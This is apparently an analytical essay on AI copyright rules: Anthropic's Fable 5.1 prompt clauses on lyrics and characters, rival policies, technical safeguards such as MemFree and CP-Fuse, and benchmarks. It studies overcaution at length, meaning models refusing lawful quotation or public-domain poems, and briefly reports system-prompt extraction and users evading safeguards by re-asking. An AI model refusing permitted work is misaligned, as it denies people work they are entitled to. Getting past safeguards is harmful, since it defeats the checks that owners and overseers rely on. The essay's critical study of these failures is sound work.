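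Claude has to judge what the finished picture would show, so leaving out the character's name makes no difference. This is a sensible response to the finding by He and colleagues that image generators often drew characters that the prompt described but didn't name.

Claude is supposed to offer something original instead, without the work's names or signature features. In one of Anthropic's examples, a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude answers that this is Sonic, declines in one sentence, and draws a skateboarding axolotl. In another, a user wants a close copy of the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*. Claude offers an original picture-book cover or a discussion of how Eric Carle's composition, palette and lettering work.

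Willison sent Fable 5.1 the hedgehog request and got the same axolotl in almost the same words. His test confirms that Claude follows the prompt, but shows little about how Claude treats characters outside the examples.

Claude must also avoid explaining what would bring a drawing closer to the original, even when a user asks it to criticize its own work. When it declines, it names the character once and doesn't describe how the character looks, since the user could reuse that description in the next request. These rules conflict slightly with another clause that lets Claude describe and analyse protected pictures in words. For example, it is hard to explain to an art student why Carle's caterpillar looks so lively without listing some of the features that would help someone copy it.

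The prompt's rules on this subject end with a list of what Claude may draw: its own characters, generic subjects such as a bat or a prism splitting light, public-domain works (but not a studio's modern redesign of one), and a person's own artwork or logo. A separate sentence allows stories about fictional characters.

The clauses above describe only Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 replaced in November 2026. Anthropic published a 31,881-character prompt for the new version on launch day, according to 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), and may have revised the copyright paragraphs. The article also reports that a hacker known as Pliny extracted and leaked 953,659 characters of instructions, about thirty times the length of the published prompt, from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

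The comparison exaggerates how much Anthropic withholds about ordinary chats, because a programming tool's prompt needs long technical descriptions of what the tool can do. But the published prompt for the chat app isn't complete either. When Willison questioned Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published text, it described further blocks of instructions, including some on web search and citation. A model can be wrong about its instructions, but the rule it described was specific and resembled one in an earlier published prompt.

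### Whether a lawsuit explains the new paragraphs

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic on August 28, 2026, four days before the date on the Fable 5.1 prompt. Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence, though the prompt includes no explanation for its rules. The clause on continued refusal supports his inference because it addresses the publishers' allegation that users can get past Claude's safeguards simply by asking again.

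But the basic rule seems to be older than the lawsuit. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* summarizes a leaked prompt for the model Anthropic released in June. According to this account, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, Claude had to keep quotes from any source under 15 words and could never reproduce lyrics, poems or full paragraphs. Leaked search instructions for Claude 4, from May 2025, contained much the same limits. Anthropic already had a reason to be careful, since its January 2025 agreement with Universal, Concord and ABKCO requires it to apply safeguards to new models. The new lawsuit may still have affected the timing and some of the wording.

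A lawsuit about songs is an even weaker explanation for the ban on drawing characters. Willison suggests that Fable had become good enough at drawing with code for the issue to arise. This fits Breunig's more general view, in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), that prompts have to keep up with changing models and products. The studios' case against Midjourney could also have played a part, though that is only a guess.

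The lawsuit may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has an entry dated November 9, more than two months after the lawsuit, and it contains neither paragraph. People use Opus 5 in the same app, so Anthropic would have had the same reason to add them there. Fable's greater capability may also have mattered, since it may have memorized more lyrics and may draw more recognizable characters.

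### Google, Meta, xAI and the EU code

The other companies' published rules mostly list what customers may not do. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, forbids using its products to violate intellectual property rights. Google allows for exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, which could cover many uses that fair use protects.

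Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama models forbids customers to infringe other people's rights, including through the models' outputs, but Meta has little power to enforce this when the models run on other people's computers. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the policy only makes users responsible for not asking it to. The models' licence also protects Meta by ending for anyone who sues the company claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property.

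xAI's policy for its assistant, Grok, lists breaking copyright and trademark law among the illegal things that users mustn't do. It doesn't explain where the limits are.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users in the documentation. The commitment applies whether a developer runs the finished product itself or supplies the model to another company.

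The words "in an infringing manner" exclude outputs that fall under the exceptions for quotation, parody or pastiche, so the code doesn't require a company to refuse a reviewer two lines of a song. It also doesn't set a maximum failure rate or explain how to decide whether a safeguard is proportionate. A music publisher could reasonably find it too loose.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright part overreach. Meta declined to sign any of it.

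### The same requests under different rules

The table compares how the published rules and US law treat six requests. For the API, it uses Anthropic's constitution and usage policy, since the app's system prompt doesn't apply there. The models may behave differently from what the documents say. "Marina" is a poem by T. S. Eliot.

| Request | Fable 5.1 in the Claude app | Claude through the API | OpenAI's Model Spec | US copyright law |
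|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lyrics of a recent song | Refuse | Refuse if it would infringe | Refuse | Usually infringes |
| One line of that song, for a review | Refuse | Usually legitimate | Not addressed; the example withholds only full lyrics | Strong fair use claim |
| All of "Marina" (1930) | Refuse | No specific limit | Allow | Public domain |
| The user's own song, pasted in line by line | Refuse | No specific limit | Help, assuming the user has the rights | The user owns it |
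| A private bedtime story about Elsa | Write it | Judge case by case | No specific rule | Uncertain |
| A drawing of Elsa for a private banner | Refuse and offer an original | Judge case by case | No specific rule | Uncertain, and weaker than for the story |

Only the first request gets roughly the same answer everywhere. The documents disagree about the other five or leave the decision to the model.

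Anthropic has good reasons to treat a story about Elsa differently from a drawing of her. Only the drawing has to copy Disney's design. Pictures are also easier to police, since anyone can recognize Elsa at a glance.

The words "at all" are harder to defend, because they leave no exception for parody. Claude may write a sketch in which Buzz Lightyear complains about Disney's ticket prices, but it may not draw the same scene as a cartoon, though both have a good fair use argument. The ban on logos also goes well beyond trademark law. A web developer who wants a "Sign in with Google" button needs Google's logo, which Google supplies for that purpose, and it won't confuse anyone. The harm to owners is probably small for now. Willison thought Claude's drawing of an axolotl wasn't very good, and a Sonic of the same quality would be unlikely to compete much with a shop-bought banner.

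Legal risk doesn't justify refusing to quote a single line in a review, since such a quotation has a strong fair use claim and no one has identified a licensing market for it. Memorization gives Anthropic a somewhat better reason to refuse. A model that starts a famous chorus may very easily produce the next line, and a rule never to start is simpler to follow than a rule to stop after two lines.

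The best argument for a flat ban is that it is easier to enforce, but it turns away people with the most ordinary reasons for asking, such as a teacher preparing a worksheet or a student checking the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The ban also contradicts the constitution, which treats brief quotation as usually legitimate. If the leaked Fable 5 prompt is genuine, Anthropic already had a workable alternative for prose, a 15-word limit. A similar allowance for lyrics would avoid most of these refusals.

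Anthropic's "before 1929" cut-off excludes a poem from 1930. That cut-off was correct for US publications in 2024, but it was already two years out of date when Anthropic published the rule. Anthropic may have wanted a margin for error, because models sometimes get dates slightly wrong. But Claude already has to decline when it is unsure of a date, so the margin mostly blocks poems whose dates Claude knows.

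Outside the United States, the same cut-off can allow too much. Eliot died in 1965, so all the poems he published are under copyright in Britain until the end of 2035, yet Claude may recite *The Waste Land*, from 1922, to a reader in London. Claude must also refuse to recite "Marina" to a reader in Boston, even though that poem is out of copyright in the United States.

Anthropic could easily fix the American half of this. The prompt already gives Claude the current date, so the rule could exempt anything published in the United States before the current year minus 95, which in 2026 means before 1931. The British half is harder because Claude would need to know where the reader is and when the author died, but most of the poets people ask for are famous enough that their dates of death are well known.

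Anthropic and OpenAI have different rules for songs that users say are their own. Someone could paste in a published song a line at a time, claim to have written it, and ask for help with the next verse. Anthropic's rule blocks this, but it also blocks real songwriters, many of whom do write a line at a time. OpenAI tells its model to assume that users have the rights to what they paste in, but forbids it to add missing protected text.

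OpenAI has the better approach here, because the only danger is in what the model adds. An assistant can help with any song it doesn't recognize, since it is unlikely to have memorized the rest, and decline to continue one it does. This will occasionally fail with a half-remembered song, so the assistant should still check its new lines. Anthropic's own rule for pictures is less strict, since the prompt lets Claude work with "a person's own artwork or logo" without requiring proof.

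### The app, the API and the other Claude models

Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API. A developer who builds a product on Fable 5.1 therefore gets the model without the two paragraphs, unless they write something similar. A person who can't get one line of a song in the Claude app might get it from another company's app that runs on the same model.

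There are good reasons for the rules to differ somewhat between developers and the chat app. A music publisher may want to search its own catalogue, and a lyric site may have a licence, so a fixed ban would break products that infringe nobody's rights. Developers also sign a contract with Anthropic and can show it their licences, which a person in a chat can't easily do. Many developers would need stricter rules than the chat app's. The children's reading app, for example, uses only public-domain books.

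None of this justifies weaker protection for full texts when the developer has no licence. Whichever product a request comes from, the copying happens on computers that Anthropic controls or rents, and the EU code makes no exception for models that a company supplies to others. The publishers' agreement, which covers new models and products generally, doesn't mention one either. Anthropic presumably relies on the model's training and on software outside the model to protect full texts in the API. If those work well, the app has less need for such a strict prompt. Otherwise, the prompt protects full texts in the app but not in the other places where people use Claude.

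It's harder to see why two models in the same app should have different rules. Under the Opus 5 prompt, Claude should help by default and decline only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". Quoting one line of a song in a review doesn't create such a risk. So on paper, if Fable 5.1 refuses, the user can switch to Opus 5 and ask again.

The two models may behave more alike than their prompts suggest. Both prompts mention an "ip_reminder", one of several notes that Anthropic can add to a conversation when an automated check or some other condition triggers it. Training may also have taught both models to withhold lyrics. But users can only see the published rules, which don't explain why the models give them different answers. Anthropic could at least state which rules apply to every model and which exist because of something particular to Fable.

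### A principle or a detailed rule

OpenAI's sentence and Anthropic's paragraphs have nearly opposite weaknesses. Almost nobody would disagree with OpenAI's sentence, partly because it decides so little. A user who wants a drawing of Elsa can't work out the likely answer from it, and an illustrator who thinks ChatGPT has copied her character can't point to a clause it broke. The two examples do settle the most common requests for exact text, and leaving the rest open lets OpenAI apply the principle sensibly to a parody or a licensed catalogue. But OpenAI then makes the real decisions in training and in internal policies that the public can't read.

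Anthropic's paragraphs are much easier to check. Anyone can see that the date is wrong or that the exemption leaves out prose, and complain about it. People outside the company would have struggled to find those faults in a general principle. The detail also helps Claude resist pressure, because a user gains nothing by arguing that two lines are fair use when the rule doesn't depend on fair use.

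Critics can fairly call the Fable 5.1 prompt too strict and the Model Spec too loose, though neither criticism applies to every rule. The prompt allows private fan fiction, which some authors would like to stop, and customers cannot override the Spec's protection of creators' rights.

The usage policies of Google, Meta and xAI come closest to the law's limits because they forbid only infringement, but they leave the legal analysis to the customer. A father making a birthday banner can't be expected to know what the Supreme Court decided in *Warhol*, and he may not realize that a policy he accepted months ago applies to a picture of Buzz Lightyear. If the model draws Buzz without comment, most people will assume they're allowed to use the picture.

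## Training and filtering a model to follow the rules

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the full lyrics of "American Pie", Don McLean's 1971 song. The assistant should decline under the companies' published rules, but publishing a rule doesn't make a model follow it. The developer has to build the rule into the product, and can do so at five points: the training data, the training that turns the model into an assistant, the system prompt, reminders during the conversation, and an output filter.

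### Removing duplicates from the training data

Repetition helps a model memorize lyrics, so developers use software to find and remove extra copies of texts such as "American Pie" from the training data. In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which this reduced copying, but they consider it only partly effective.

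Software can easily match identical pages, but it has more trouble with lyrics that have guitar chords printed between the lines, or with fifty reviews that each quote a different verse. Deduplication also ignores copyright status, so it makes a model less likely to remember public-domain works such as Keats's "To Autumn" correctly. Removing copyrighted works altogether can make the model worse, since they include much of the best writing available.

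A related method, the goldfish loss, leaves some tokens out of the training loss. The model never learns to predict those tokens in that text, so its output tends to depart from the original when it reaches one. Abad and colleagues tested this on models they had deliberately made to memorize short stories, leaving out about one token in 16. In the 5% of outputs with the most copying, exact matches averaged 85 to 120 characters, compared with more than 1,100 after ordinary training.

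### Training on examples and written rules

Developers next train the model to behave as an assistant. They give it example requests with good answers, then reward it for new answers that human raters or another model score highly. Some developers also train the model on the rules themselves. In OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers.

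A model trained this way can recognise the "American Pie" request even if the user misspells the title or writes in Spanish. It can also learn to explain what the song means instead of refusing to discuss it. But OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow its Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new rule, accidentally teach something inconsistent, or miss rare situations. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a published rule may not yet apply to the models people are using.

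Training a model to decline requests for lyrics doesn't necessarily stop it from producing them when nobody has requested them. The music publishers say Claude did this when they asked for a song about Buddy Holly. The lyrics also remain in the model's parameters.

### System prompts and reminders

A company can change a system prompt in a day without retraining the model, but the prompt works only as well as the model follows instructions. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) tested three large models by telling them not to output copyrighted material and then giving them extracts from novels to continue. The instruction hardly reduced copying, and one model copied slightly more. These were base models without assistant training, so the test probably understates how much a prompt reduces copying in Claude or ChatGPT.

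In a long conversation, the system prompt may be thousands of words away from the latest request, but a reminder can repeat the rule next to that request. Claude's "ip_reminder" is one example, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) can trigger it. The prompt that Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 doesn't include the reminder's wording or specify whether the classifier checks the user's message, Claude's answer or both. A classifier that checks only requests would catch "give me the words of American Pie" but would miss those lyrics if they appeared in Claude's answer to a request for a new song about Buddy Holly.

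Anthropic promises that its reminders will never reduce Claude's restrictions. This sensibly protects against users who type fake reminders, but it also means that reminders can only make Claude more cautious. If the classifier misclassifies "To Autumn" as a modern poem, Anthropic can't use a later reminder to tell Claude that the poem is free to recite.

### Output filters in use

If the model starts reciting "American Pie" despite the earlier layers, an output filter with the song in its index can stop the recital, whatever the user asked for. The filter will miss songs that aren't in its index, and it may miss a garbled version of one that is. It also can't easily distinguish a recital from a review that quotes the song, so the match length that triggers it matters a great deal.

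| Filter | Match length that triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's recitation stop | Not given | The answer stops |
| GitHub Copilot, public code | About 150 characters | Copilot discards the suggestion or shows its source |
| Azure, song lyrics | More than 11 words | Azure flags the text for the developer |
| Azure, news articles | More than 200 characters | Azure flags the text for the developer |
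| Azure, creative prose in recipes | 40 characters or more | Azure flags the text for the developer |

Developers can use the filter in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to check a model's output. Microsoft allows links to lyric pages, public-domain works, plain lists of ingredients, and brief factual summaries of the news. The 11-word limit would usually let a reviewer quote one line of a song but not two. Microsoft doesn't explain the number, though it may come from *Infopaq* (2009), in which the EU's top court held that an 11-word extract can be protected.

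The Azure filter has large gaps. Microsoft suggests using it to catch excerpts from books, but none of the filter's four text categories (lyrics, news, recipes and selected web content) covers books or poems. "Selected web content" currently includes only the medical site WebMD. The index for a separate code filter ends in April 2023.

GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes the first filter for its programming assistant, Copilot, an option introduced that June to hide suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring spaces. The document also says that blocking doesn't suit every use. Copilot can now show the matching code's source and licence instead. It compares a suggestion and the code around it with an index of public code on GitHub, which the company refreshes every few months. GitHub says this typically finds a match for less than 1% of suggestions. Some Copilot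 products can show these references but can't block matches.

Showing the source works well for code, because much public code has a licence that allows copying if the programmer gives credit or meets other conditions. But crediting Don McLean doesn't give anyone permission to copy "American Pie", so the closest equivalent for lyrics is to withhold the words and link to a licensed page.

Gemini's filter is the least transparent of the three. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* explains that the model stops with the code "RECITATION" when its output "may resemble certain data", but doesn't identify the data or the length of match.

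Developers complain that the filter also stops harmless work:

- Daniel, in *finishReason*, a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, described a legal assistant that summarizes contracts, leases and police reports that users upload. Gemini repeatedly stopped partway through an answer, and users saw only a generic error.
- Halas, in *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, was translating a personal website. The sources that Gemini cited for the supposed copying were all pages of that site.
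- In *Encountering the finishReason*, a developer who was extracting text from documents had stated in the prompt that the company held the rights. The filter still stopped the output.
- *RECITATION stops for random generations or public info* concerns public PDFs from the US Food and Drug Administration. Works by federal employees generally have no US copyright.

These posts don't show how often the filter makes mistakes, because people rarely go to a forum to report that it worked. But they do show a weakness in the design. A filter that only checks the output against an index can't recognize text that the user uploaded and therefore already has. Google could reduce the problem by also checking the output against the user's own documents and allowing passages that appear there. This wouldn't release any protected text that wasn't already in the conversation.

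Google, GitHub and Microsoft don't give rates of missed copying or mistaken blocks in these documents. GitHub's 1% figure is a rate of matches, not errors. OpenAI describes the Spec as only one part of a system that includes monitoring and other layers, and doesn't claim that it covers all of the company's training or internal policies. Anthropic told a court that it filters Claude's output, but its agreement with the music publishers doesn't describe the filter. Companies have some reason to keep exact thresholds private, since people could try to stay just below them. Error rates would be much less useful for evading the safeguards, and would give songwriters and users a much better way to judge whether they work.

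### Blocking known word sequences during generation

Some research methods intervene while the model is choosing each token. One of the simplest is MemFree, from 2023:

1. The developer lists every sequence of a fixed length, such as ten tokens, in the protected works. A compact data structure called a Bloom filter stores the list. It never misses a listed sequence, though it occasionally flags one that isn't on the list.
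2. The model proposes its most likely next token.
3. The software checks whether that token would complete a listed sequence.
4. If it would, the software rejects the token and tries the next most likely one.

If Keats's line "Season of mists and mellow fruitfulness" were still protected and the list used four-word sequences, the software would reject "and" after "Season of mists", so the model might write "with" instead. It could then finish the line with "mellow fruitfulness", because none of the new line's four-word sequences would be on the list. The method would prevent an exact copy, but anyone who knows the poem would recognize the line.

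*SCOPE* (2025), which proposes controlling the model's internal representation of meaning instead, also notes that MemFree stops verbatim repetition but can miss text with small changes. For "American Pie", MemFree would work best when a model recites the lyrics exactly and worst when it gets them slightly wrong, as models often do.

### Combining models trained on separate data

CP-Fuse, the method that Abad and colleagues propose, doesn't need a list of forbidden sequences:

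1. The developer divides the training data in two, so that no protected work appears in both halves.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each half.
3. For each new token, both models give a probability to every possible choice.
4. The software combines these probabilities, giving less weight to the model that has had more influence on the answer so far.

The combined probability of a token is proportional to

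p₁ᵅ × p₂ᵝ

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities, and α and β are the weights. Suppose only model 1 has seen "American Pie", and the answer has reached the middle of a verse. Model 1 gives the song's next word a probability of 0.98, and model 2 gives it 0.02. Model 1 gives some other, ordinary word 0.005, and model 2 gives it 0.30.

With equal weights of 0.5, the song's word scores √(0.98 × 0.02) = 0.14, and the ordinary word scores √(0.005 × 0.30) = 0.039. The song's word is still more than three times as likely. But model 1 has dominated the verse so far, so CP-Fuse shifts weight toward model 2. With weights of 0.2 for model 1 and 0.8 for model 2, the scores become 0.044 and 0.13, and the ordinary word is now three times as likely.

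Abad and colleagues tested CP-Fuse on models with 7 billion parameters. For each kind of text, they trained two models, each on its own set of 3,000 examples, and repeated the examples 50 times so that the models would memorize them. The table gives the average length of exact matches, in characters, in the 5% of outputs with the most copying. These figures are averaged across the two sets. The last two columns show quality on new tasks.

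| Method | Code | Maths abstracts | Stories | Coding tasks solved | Story fluency (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1,432 | 1,484 | 1,229 | 42–43% | 2.2 |
| System prompt | 1,367 | 1,014 | 1,105 | 41% | 2.0 |
| MemFree | 161 | 105 | 61 | 32% | 1.7 |
| CP-Fuse | 69 | 52 | 27 | 47% | 2.2 |

Abad and colleagues report that CP-Fuse cut exact copying by a factor of more than 25, although the factor for code was about 21. For stories, the copying that remained was close to the level of coincidence, since models that had never seen a story still matched its text for 23 to 26 characters.

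MemFree shortened the matches but did more damage to the output. It sometimes avoided a listed sequence by adding a space or a spelling mistake, and in code it could change a variable's name and break the program. A plagiarism detector still rated its code as almost entirely copied (0.96 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a full match), while CP-Fuse's code scored 0.03.

Few real models memorize their data as thoroughly as the ones in this experiment, which made the test harder for CP-Fuse. But the researchers could divide the examples cleanly, which made it easier. Someone protecting "American Pie" would have to put every copy of the lyrics in the same half of the training data, including those in chord sheets and reviews. If both models had memorized the song, CP-Fuse could reproduce it. Abad and colleagues haven't tested the method on real songs or books. They also started with models whose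 stories scored only 2.2 out of 5, so the test doesn't show how CP-Fuse affects good writing.

### Near access-freeness

CP-Fuse builds on a mathematical definition by Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. In the United States, an owner who alleges copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar, so two poets who independently write the same poem don't infringe each other's copyright. The definition therefore compares a model with one that never had access to the work.

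A model is near access-free if, for every protected work C, every prompt x and every possible output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

Here p is the model's probability of producing y, and safe_C is the same probability for a model trained without C. The number k limits how far apart the two may be, so a smaller k gives stronger protection.

Suppose a model that has never seen "American Pie" has a one in 10³⁰ chance of writing a particular verse. If k is 10, the protected model can be at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to write it, or about one in 10²⁷. If k is 90, the limit rises to about one in 800. If k is 100, the limit is above 1, so there is effectively no limit. The guarantee is also weaker for short phrases. If the model that has never seen the song would write a four-word hook once in a million tries, the protected model could write it about once in a thousand tries, even with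 k at 10.

Nobody can train a separate model without each song in the world, so Vyas and colleagues divide the data in two, as CP-Fuse does.

Anchored Decoding, a 2026 successor, doesn't require dividing the data. It pairs a large, capable model with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the software stays as close as it can to the large model's probabilities without moving further from the small model's than a set budget allows. Unused budget carries over to later steps. The starting budget is smaller if the large model seems to have memorized the prompt, because most copying happens early in an answer.

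The researchers tested six pairs of models on extracts from 16 copyrighted novels. They compared methods at settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the large and small models. These are the results for a small model of 1.8 billion parameters paired with Llama 3.1 70B. Factual accuracy is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported.

| Method | Factual accuracy | Fluency (out of 5) |
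|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 20% | 3.2 |
| MemFree | 37% | 3.2 |
| TokenSwap | 44% | 3.8 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 |

TokenSwap, from 2025, takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the small model and leaves the rest unchanged. System prompts did not reach the 75% level with any pair. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-Fuse, which is designed for two equally capable models. Anchored Decoding slowed this pair down by only about 10%, which a company could easily accept. But He, Hayase and colleagues tested base models, so it isn't clear how well the method would work in an assistant. The method's standard version also limits the average difference between the models over an answer, which is a weaker guarantee than the formula above provides.

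#### Why the guarantee doesn't settle infringement

Vyas and colleagues don't claim that their definition rules out infringement in every case. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves that a model can meet the definition and still reproduce its training data word for word. The guarantee covers one answer at a time, and small leaks can add up over many answers. Cohen's examples are artificial models built for the proof, and he accepts that the definition may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

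Cohen also describes a legal objection by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann. A defendant who copied a song from one source can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from another. The formula allows a protected verse if the comparison model would also have produced it, perhaps because that model learned the words from a quotation the developer failed to remove, but a court may reject this defense for the same reason.

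The formula can also forbid too much. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) argues that copyright law encourages people to reuse the unprotected parts of a work, and sometimes the protected parts too. If only one book reports a fact, a model trained on the book will be far more likely to state that fact than a model that wasn't. The formula counts this difference against the model, although anyone may repeat the fact. It can also count against a parody, which needs to resemble its target.

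The legal objections are convincing against treating near access-freeness as a legal test, but they don't show that the methods are useless. A company that wants its model to recite fewer verses can measure whether CP-Fuse or Anchored Decoding helps, whether or not a court would accept the formula. The practical objection is probably more serious, since a developer has to find every page that contains part of a protected work.

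Cohen proposes a guarantee that someone who would be very unlikely to copy a work when using a model that had never seen it would also be unlikely to copy it with the real model. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single training example, can provide this guarantee if no more than one item in the training data derives from each protected work. "American Pie" doesn't meet that condition because many items in the training data derive from it. The guarantee also weakens as the number of protected works grows, and Cohen considers the result mostly theoretical.

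### How refusals spread

A model trained not to recite copyrighted lyrics must still recite those in the public domain. Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand requests for recent lyrics and has it refuse every one. The developer wants the model to learn "refuse if the song is under copyright", but "refuse if someone asks for the words of a song" fits all thousand examples equally well. The second rule is also easier to learn, because the word "lyrics" appears in the request, while the model has to recall the publication date.

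A model that learns the simpler rule will refuse a request for a hymn from 1850. It may also refuse one for "To Autumn", because a request for a poem looks much like a request for a song. It might even refuse to write new lyrics for an imaginary band in a user's short story. If the requests refused in the training examples often mention Elsa or Harry Potter, the model may learn to refuse because of the name and decline a bedtime story that the written rules allow.

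OpenAI's warning about right answers for the wrong reasons describes this kind of failure but doesn't use copyright as an example. It is therefore uncertain how far copyright refusals spread in current assistants.

Scoring can make the problem worse. Suppose the developer deducts 10 points when the model recites a protected text and 1 point when it refuses a free one. If q is the probability that the text is protected, reciting costs 10q points on average and refusing costs 1 − q. The model scores better by refusing whenever

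10q > 1 − q, or q > 1/11

At that ratio, the model should refuse any text with more than about a 9% chance of being protected, including a poem that is 90% likely to be in the public domain. The developer may have good reason to treat copying as the worse mistake, but should choose the ratio knowing that the model will refuse some old poems that are probably in the public domain.

Extra layers can also add needless refusals. Suppose the model, the reminder and the output filter each miss 10% of protected lyrics and wrongly block 2% of lawful requests. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.1% of the protected lyrics would get through, but the system would block nearly 6% of the lawful requests. Real layers probably make many of the same mistakes, so both figures are only illustrations.

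The most direct remedy is to train on pairs of requests that look alike but need different answers. A developer could pair a request for "To Autumn" with one for a poem from 2015, or a request for a new story about Elsa with one for the script of *Frozen*. The model then can't answer both correctly by reacting only to the word "poem" or to Elsa's name. Giving the reason for the rule also helps, because a model that has learned why it withholds "American Pie" is more likely to recognize that the reason doesn't apply to a hymn.

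A good output filter would also let the developer train the model to be less cautious. The filter can catch long matches to copyrighted text, while the model judges whether a reviewer needs to quote a line or whether a poem is old enough to recite. When the filter stops an answer, the software should send the request back to the model to try again. Someone who asked for the lyrics to "American Pie" would then get a short explanation and a link to them, rather than half a verse and an error message.

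## Testing for wrongful copying and needless refusal

An assistant that refused every request would get a perfect score on any test that measured only copying. Developers therefore need to measure both how often an assistant reproduces protected expression that the rule requires it to withhold (wrongful copying) and how often it refuses a request that the rule requires it to fulfill, such as one for Keats's "To Autumn" (needless refusal).

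In *SHIELD*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) counted how often eight models refused requests for copyrighted and public-domain texts. They asked for the openings of 50 best-selling books under copyright and 100 in the public domain, the lyrics of the 100 songs most streamed on Spotify, and 100 public-domain poems. They requested each work twice, once by naming it and once by pasting in its first 50 words. The table shows how often four of the models refused, averaged over both kinds of prompt.

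| Model | Protected books | Protected lyrics | Public-domain books | Public-domain poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 58.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 48% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 2.5% | 17% | 14.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused three-quarters of the requests for books, whether or not the books were under copyright. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused requests for texts that were free to copy more often than requests for protected ones. GPT-4o was best at distinguishing protected texts from free ones, but only when the user named the work. It refused 98% of requests in which the user named a protected book and none in which the user pasted in the opening instead. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current assistants.

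A low refusal rate doesn't prove that a model copies. Mistral 7B refused about 1% of the prompts for text from protected books but reproduced very little of that text, probably because it had memorized little. Testers therefore have to compare responses with the original texts as well as count refusals.

Needless refusals also appear in tests unrelated to copyright. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that GPT models sometimes declined to repeat passages from Wikipedia, citing copyright, although Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its text if they give credit.

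### OpenAI's test of its own rules

In March 2026 OpenAI released a test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 "focus areas", each an important clause of the Spec. Every conversation comes with a short note on what counts as following that clause.

GPT-5 Thinking, given the Spec and the note, grades each response five times from 1 to 7, and the median is the final score. A 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-5 Thinking had the highest compliance rate at 89%, while GPT-4o complied 72% of the time. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model in the comparison, complied 87% of the time.

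The published results don't include a figure for copyright, and probably very few prompts test it. The test has about 2.6 prompts per focus area. If OpenAI's one-sentence rule on creators is a single focus area of average size, two or three prompts test it. A model that failed all three would lose half a percentage point overall. *Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI's guide to the software, says that OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, but 60 responses to three prompts still cover only three situations.

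Guo and Wolfe call the test a "low-resolution view" and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often people make such requests. The prompts are also simple, everyday and text-only, so they can't test whether ChatGPT will draw Elsa or provide lyrics when a user asks again after a refusal.

An overall score can also hide a weak area. In a sample run in the software guide, GPT-4o mini scored 62% overall but only 39% in the section on doing its best work. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* has a better way of scoring responses to requests for disallowed content, with one score for avoiding unsafe answers and another for avoiding excessive refusals. Copyright tests should likewise score wrongful copying and needless refusal separately.

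*SpecEval* (2025), a broader audit by outsiders, tests 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and reports consistent gaps between the rules and what the models do. For its main results, each model is judged by a model from the same company. That is a fair way to check whether a company's models agree with one another, but models trained alike may share a mistake, such as treating all poems as copyrighted.

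### Copying a plot without copying a sentence

Early academic tests mostly looked for repeated wording. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) also checks for copied plots and characters, because a story can infringe without sharing a sentence with the original.

In one test for copied wording, researchers gave a model 200 words from one of 16 copyrighted books and compared its continuation with the book's next 50 words. They counted a response as copying if it scored above 0.8 on a measure of how many words the two texts share in the same order, where 1 is a perfect match.

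The test of plot and character used 118 novels. Each prompt gave the model a story opening taken from an event in one of the novels and told it to write an original story. The researchers had used GPT-4 to list about 20 key events from a study guide to each novel. A smaller model then checked which of these events appeared in the new story, and more than five counted as copying. For characters, the researchers searched for names and set the threshold at three, not counting names already in the prompt.

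| Model | Wording | Plot events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
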